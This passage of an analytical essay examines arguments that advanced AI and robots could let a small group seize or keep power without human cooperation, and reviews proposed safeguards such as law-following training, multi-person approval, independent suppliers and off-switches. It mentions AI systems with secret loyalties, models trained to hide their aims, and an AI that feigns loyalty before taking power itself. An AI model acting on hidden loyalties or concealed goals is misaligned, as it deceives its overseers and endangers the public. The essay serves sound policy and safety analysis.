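4. Machines with that loyalty would carry out orders that many people would refuse.
5. Therefore one person or a small group could take power, or keep it, without anyone else's cooperation.

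The conclusion concerns what could happen and leaves open how likely it is. It assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as strategy and weapons design, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. When the three researchers published the argument in April 2025, they thought these capabilities were far beyond existing systems but might be only five or ten years away.

The premise that rulers need people is the easiest to defend. In a study of how dictatorships work, Svolik (2012) argues that dictators face threats from both the masses and the elites who help them rule. AI could weaken both threats. Robots could put down a revolt, and a dictator who did not need generals or ministers would have less reason to share power with them. Forethought expects that a dictator could eventually replace even the people who had helped him take over.

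The ruler's helpers might foresee that machines will replace them, which would give him a commitment problem. He can promise them wealth and high office, but he will gain by breaking the promise once machines can do their work. They therefore have good reason to refuse to help while he still needs them, although each may be afraid to refuse alone.

### Loyal machines and exclusive access

Forethought identifies three conditions that would make a coup easier. One is singular loyalty, in which an institution's AI systems openly put its leader's orders first. A head of state is often the army's formal commander, so he would have a respectable reason to ask for this. In one scenario, which could occur even if nobody is planning a coup, an army in a hurry trains its robots to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first when they conflict.

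An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve the army or government that uses it but actually serves someone else, such as the head of the company that built it. The governor of Aleppo had such a loyalty when he led his wing of the Mamluk army off the field in 1516. He took only his own men, whereas one compromised AI system could control thousands of machines. Researchers have trained AI models to hide their aims until they can act on them, although in 2025 Forethought considered such deception easy to detect.

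Exclusive access means that a few people can use much better AI than everyone else. This could help them even if the army had no robots, for example by giving them better political advice than their opponents. It resembles Hariri and Wingender's coercive imbalance, in which rulers acquired modern weapons before their subjects had the means to resist.

AI could also strengthen an elected leader who still relied on human soldiers. Forethought notes that governments have legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a government could investigate all its opponents for minor offences and leave its supporters alone. AI systems loyal to the leader would not delay the work or alert the press, as human officials can.

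### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose influence while keeping all their legal rights. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* describes how this might happen. A few people could use AI to take control of institutions, the owners of AI could become so rich that governments depended on them, and everyone else could find it harder to understand what was happening. Large projects now require many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. With enough AI, a small group could carry out projects this large without having to persuade anyone else.

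Hadshar told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025 that she did not expect the United States to take away anyone's vote. In her scenario, Americans still vote after AI has taken their jobs, but political parties use AI tools to choose candidates, and the tools favour the companies that made them. The candidates compete over who will pay the most generous benefits, while a small group of very rich people decides on foreign policy and investment. Soldiers and officials would have little chance to stop this by refusing orders, because no single order would be shocking enough.

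The closest historical parallel may be Scheve and Stasavage's argument that ordinary people lost some of their influence over taxes on the rich when mass armies disappeared, even though they kept the vote. But their evidence is weakest on this point. Hadshar also acknowledges that almost everyone, including most people who are powerful today, would be worse off in her scenario, so they would have good reason to prevent it if they noticed in time.

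Von Knebel reaches a similar conclusion by asking why democracies have lasted. He argues that they have tended to grow richer, win more wars and use information better than dictatorships. Soviet planners, for example, could not process enough information to run an economy well. AI might solve that problem for a modern dictator. It might also remove any advantage democracies have in innovation by automating research. Elites would then gain little from democracy and, if inequality had grown, would have more to lose to voters who wanted to tax them. They might still pay for basic services to keep the population content, as the Gulf monarchies do.

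The point about information is plausible but untested. Soviet planners also received false reports from managers who feared punishment, and faster computers would not have made those reports accurate. To avoid this problem, a dictator would have to automate the managers as well.

### Whether the historical studies support the argument

The historian Harold James made the military part of the argument in a 2023 article for Project Syndicate. He wrote that medieval nobles claimed political power because they fought, and lost their legitimacy when they retired to court. Mass armies later made war and politics democratic. Now that machines are taking over the fighting, he thinks power is moving away from the people again. He gives the example of Russia, whose government already avoids relying on educated city-dwellers by fighting in Ukraine with mercenaries, prisoners and men from outlying regions.

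James's account of the nobles is too simple. French nobles had stopped leading armies against the king by 1653, but they kept their legal privileges until 1789, when they still held most of the army's officer posts. The revolution that ended those privileges had many causes besides the nobles' loss of independent military power. James is right that both world wars led to extensions of the vote, but governments had also extended it in peacetime, and they did not take it back when they ended conscription.

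Von Knebel cites Onorato and colleagues for the claim that leaders found it easier to raise large armies if they extended political rights at the same time. But their study is about the size of armies, which they explain mainly by railways and precision weapons. The 2012 version considers equal rights as a rival explanation for large armies, with examples that include land reform by the Chinese Communists in the 1940s, but this is a hypothesis to be tested, not a finding that governments granted the vote to get soldiers. The study better supports another step in his argument, that new weapons can reduce the need for soldiers.

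Ticchi and Vindigni argue that rulers granted the vote to motivate soldiers, but they support this mainly with a mathematical model and a few historical examples. They limit the theory to mass armies of conscripts and exclude professional armies of volunteers. Under their model, replacing American volunteers with robots would not end an exchange of votes for service, because the United States has had no conscripts since 1973. Von Knebel also cites them for the claim that European countries mostly introduced universal suffrage around major wars. The dates they list fit, but several of the countries stayed neutral.

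The best statistical support comes from Ingesson and colleagues, although they found a link only between wartime conscription and votes for men. Von Knebel cites Hariri and Wingender for the claim that citizens demanded the vote in return for war taxes. Their paper discusses bargaining over taxes but mainly tests whether repressive weapons hold back democracy. That result would better support his separate claim that AI will make repression cheaper, though there are doubts about whether the weapons were what held democracy back.

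Von Knebel also focuses on reforms that rulers started or agreed to and leaves out revolutions, which makes it less surprising that he finds rulers' interests more important than their fear of being overthrown. Russians and Germans gained equal votes through revolutions in 1917 and 1918. Cases like these suggest that the ability to revolt mattered more than his review implies.

Forethought relies less on the history of the vote. Its main historical claim is that people's reluctance to carry out illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power. Events in Petrograd, Moscow and Seoul support this, while the killings in Beijing and Gwangju show that the check often fails. AI would therefore remove a real but unreliable check.

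### When soldiers' effort stops mattering

In the simplified version of Ticchi and Vindigni's model, soldiers fight hard only if the extra chance of victory, multiplied by the reward, at least equals the cost of their effort. Suppose again that fighting hard costs each soldier 3 units and raises the chance of victory from 40 to 70 per cent. A reward of 10 units is then just enough. Now suppose the army acquires machines that raise the chance of victory to 60 per cent when soldiers hold back, while the chance with full effort stays at 70 per cent. Fighting hard now adds only 10 percentage points, so the reward has to rise to 30 units. If the machines win 70 per cent of the time whatever the soldiers do, effort adds nothing and no reward is large enough.

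The ruler would stop offering a reward well before that point. Suppose victory is worth 100 units to him per soldier, and he pays the reward only if he wins. Before the machines arrive, offering the reward leaves him with 0.7 × (100 − 10) = 63 units on average, compared with 40 if he offers nothing. Afterwards, offering it leaves him with 0.7 × (100 − 30) = 49, compared with 60 if he offers nothing. The soldiers' effort would still make victory more likely, but not by enough to justify the reward. With these numbers, he stops offering it once their effort adds less than about 14.5 percentage points to his chance of winning.

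However, Ticchi and Vindigni define military effort broadly enough to include the women who replaced conscripts in factories. By that definition, the people who build, repair and pilot drones also contribute to the chance of victory. Even with robots at the front, a ruler whose army relies on large numbers of people behind the lines will still have a military reason to reward them.

If human effort of any kind no longer affected the result, rulers would lose this reason to grant the vote. They might still have others, such as fear of revolt or a need for workers and taxpayers. People who already have the vote would keep it in the model, which assumes that the rich can never take it back. That assumption is reasonable if citizens can resist with strikes, protests or help from sympathetic soldiers, but much less safe if machines have made all three ineffective.

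### Hostile populations

Readers commenting on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argued about whether robots could control a hostile country. One thought the hard part of an occupation was persuading people to accept the government, and that robots would be no better at this than riflemen. Without that acceptance, the commenter argued, a ruler would get little out of a modern economy. The commenter thought the same applied to a government facing mass protests, because repression could leave it in effect occupying its own country.

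Another commenter replied that a ruler might want only mines and raw materials, which robots could guard whether or not the local people accepted him. The first commenter answered that insurgents could still cut off the mines unless the ruler was willing to kill or drive out everyone nearby. A third thought the disagreement depended on how willing rulers would be to do that.

Some rulers are willing to use violence on a very large scale. Assad's war drove millions of Syrians from their homes, and he stayed in power for more than a decade after the first protests, governing a ruined economy. His experience suggests that a ruler needs popular acceptance to run a prosperous country but can survive without it in a poor one. He still needed loyal troops and foreign allies. A ruler with enough reliable robots might need neither, so the objection hardly applies to one who does not mind ruling a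 poor country.

### Workers and taxpayers

A government with a robot army would still need people to grow food, run power stations and pay taxes. Nicholas II agreed to an elected parliament in 1905 partly because of a general strike. Hadshar told Qureshi that labour is unusual among valuable goods because nobody can take it from its owner. A ruler can imprison workers, but that does not get the work done.

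This protection lasts only as long as people do most of the work. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from people's work. If half the workforce goes on strike, it loses 40% of its revenue. If AI companies and machines later provide 75% of revenue, the same strike costs it only 12.5%. Such a government could afford to wait for the strikers to run out of money.

Oil-dependent countries give some idea of what could follow. Governments with large revenues from natural resources tend to become less accountable to their citizens, which political scientists call the "resource curse". Forethought thinks taxes on AI companies could have a similar effect. Von Knebel adds that if the rich can move their wealth abroad, voters cannot tax them very heavily, so they have less to fear from democracy. Owners of oil wells cannot move their wealth and have more reason to oppose democracy. Data centres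 are also hard to move, but AI models and the people who build them are not, so the comparison with oil is imperfect.

The resource curse is not inevitable, since Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969 and has remained one. But Norwegians kept their jobs, and the state still depended on them for much more than votes. A country whose citizens had no economic role would be in a new situation.

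### AI in many hands

If powerful AI became cheap and widely available, citizens and opposition parties could use it too. According to Hadshar, this could happen if competition led companies to sell their best models to everyone, if more companies reached the frontier, or if the effect of AI improving AI was too weak to give any company a lasting lead. AI could also make it easier for large groups of people to agree on what they want and act together.

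Forethought responds that the most dangerous abilities, such as designing weapons, are unlikely to reach the public. Companies also use new models themselves for months before releasing them, and that delay could matter much more if progress sped up.

Having AI is also different from having an army. An opposition party with an excellent model could get better legal advice and detect government lies more easily, but neither would stop armed robots. Software is cheap to copy, while robots, factories and power stations are not. Widespread AI would therefore protect people more against the gradual loss of influence that Hadshar describes than against a government that already had an automated army.

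### Machines a ruler cannot trust

AI systems sometimes do things their makers did not intend, so a dictator who relied entirely on them would be taking a serious risk. Hadshar thinks this risk could discourage people from using AI to seize power, since the systems might turn on them. The Abbasid caliphs and Ottoman sultans made a similar mistake by relying on slave soldiers.

The fear will discourage a would-be dictator only if he knows about the problem. Forethought points out that an AI system with hidden aims could seem perfectly loyal, help him take power and later take it from him. The population would lose its say in government in either case. Unreliable machines could also serve his immediate purpose well enough. The Mamluks served as soldiers for decades before they overthrew the dynasty that had bought them as slaves.

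### Guns came long before votes

The main objection to Smith's history is that guns came centuries before most men could vote. This objection also applies to James and to the military part of von Knebel's argument. It is weaker against Forethought, whose argument requires only that people's ability to refuse has limited what rulers can do, not that guns or conscription created democracy.

Another problem with the objection is that a condition can be necessary for democracy without being enough to produce it. Rulers' dependence on cooperation could be essential to democracy even though many rulers who depended on their people never gave them the vote. Costa Rica and the countries that ended conscription show that democracy can survive when the government does not need soldiers, but no country has shown whether it can survive when the government also does not need officials or workers.

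### Law-following machines

If machines replace the people who might refuse an unlawful order, something else will have to stop such orders. Forethought's most general proposal is to train AI systems to follow the law rather than any one person. A robot trained this way would refuse to help with a coup even if the president ordered it to.

The law is often least clear during a crisis. When President Yoon declared martial law in 2024, South Korea's Constitutional Court took four months to remove him from office, but the soldiers he sent to the National Assembly had to decide what to do within hours. Machines in their place would have needed a way to judge which orders were lawful. Forethought considers training them to follow the intentions of whoever wrote their rules, to predict how a committee of judges would rule, or to interpret the text for themselves. The first two could give too much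 power to the rule-writers or the committee, while the third could lead the machines to act on unforeseen loopholes. The researchers recommend testing the systems on as many unusual cases as possible, but they do not claim to have solved the problem.

A government can act lawfully and still be tyrannical. The soldiers who mutinied in Petrograd in 1917 broke Russian military law, and a Chinese military court tried General Xu for refusing to send troops into Beijing. Machines that strictly followed the law would probably have obeyed orders in both cases. Training AI to follow the law could therefore protect a democracy against an illegal coup, but it would do little for people whose government had already rewritten the laws.

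Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, that AI weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. Only human soldiers could then put down an uprising, and they could still refuse. This would preserve more of the old check on rulers than training machines to follow the law would. But a government would have to keep enough human soldiers to suppress an uprising, and a ruler could try to evade the rule by calling his opponents foreign agents.

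### Approval by several people

Armies could also require several people to approve any major order to their machines, and perhaps let a court veto it. Suppose five people must all agree, and each has a 30 per cent chance of refusing an unlawful order, whatever the others do. At least one will refuse about 83 per cent of the time. The requirement would also cause delays in war and block some lawful orders. If each person refuses a lawful order 2 per cent of the time, about one lawful order in ten will be blocked.

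The 83 per cent figure assumes that the five approvers decide independently. A president who appoints all five can choose people who think alike or who owe him their careers. In Seoul, the officers who stalled ranked below the generals, so five senior approvers might have let Yoon's orders through.

Forethought's other version may work better for this reason. It would put each small group of machines under a different junior officer, so a general could use a large force only if many people below him cooperated. But it would lose some of the speed and staff savings that make automation attractive, and armies under pressure from a rival might not accept that.

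### Independent suppliers and audits

Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several independent companies. If one company's systems were secretly loyal to its chief executive, the other companies' systems could resist them. The suppliers would have to use different AI models, since robot makers that relied on the same model could share the same hidden fault.

Having several suppliers protects a government from a disloyal company, but it doesn't protect citizens from their government. It may even weaken citizens' position, since the government can more easily get around a supplier that refuses a dangerous demand.

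Audits for secret loyalties involve a similar trade-off. Hadshar told Qureshi that a well-meaning company might secretly include a way to switch off its systems if a government used them to seize power. An audit that found every hidden loyalty would also remove this protection. She worries that some safeguards may only change who is most likely to end up with too much power.

### Weapons that refuse orders

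An autonomous weapon could itself be able to refuse orders. Arthur Holland Michel, in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons* (2026), compares this to a chatbot refusing to explain how to make mustard gas. The weapon might similarly refuse to attack a target too close to many civilians. Amnesty International objects to autonomous weapons partly because they cannot refuse an illegal order, which implies that it would object less if they could.

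Holland Michel is more doubtful. He argues that a commander whose weapon stops him from breaking the law has not chosen to obey it, so it is unclear whether he has complied with it. This matters for assigning responsibility in war, but less to the people he would have attacked, who are equally safe whether he changed his mind or the weapon stopped him.

Human refusal can also spread, and this difference matters more for the balance of power. The Volynsky regiment's mutiny spread from barracks to barracks, for reasons that no one had written down in advance. Machines that run the same software will tend to make the same decision, so they will probably all refuse an order or all carry it out. They could refuse more dependably than soldiers in situations their designers foresaw, but not at all in others.

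Forethought suggests, as a last resort, an off-switch that people can operate remotely and that does not depend on the AI's judgement. It could stop machines taking part in a coup, as long as the person planning the coup did not control the switch. But anyone who controlled it could also disarm the country, so a government would have to decide whom to trust with it.

### Who could remove the safeguards

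A leader who wanted more power could try to remove these protections first. Forethought accepts this but thinks they would still help, since some leaders would seize power only if it were easy. It also argues that some protections would be hard for a leader to remove alone, such as a company's terms of service, which a government cannot change without the company's agreement. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows the limits of this protection, because a government can switch to another company.
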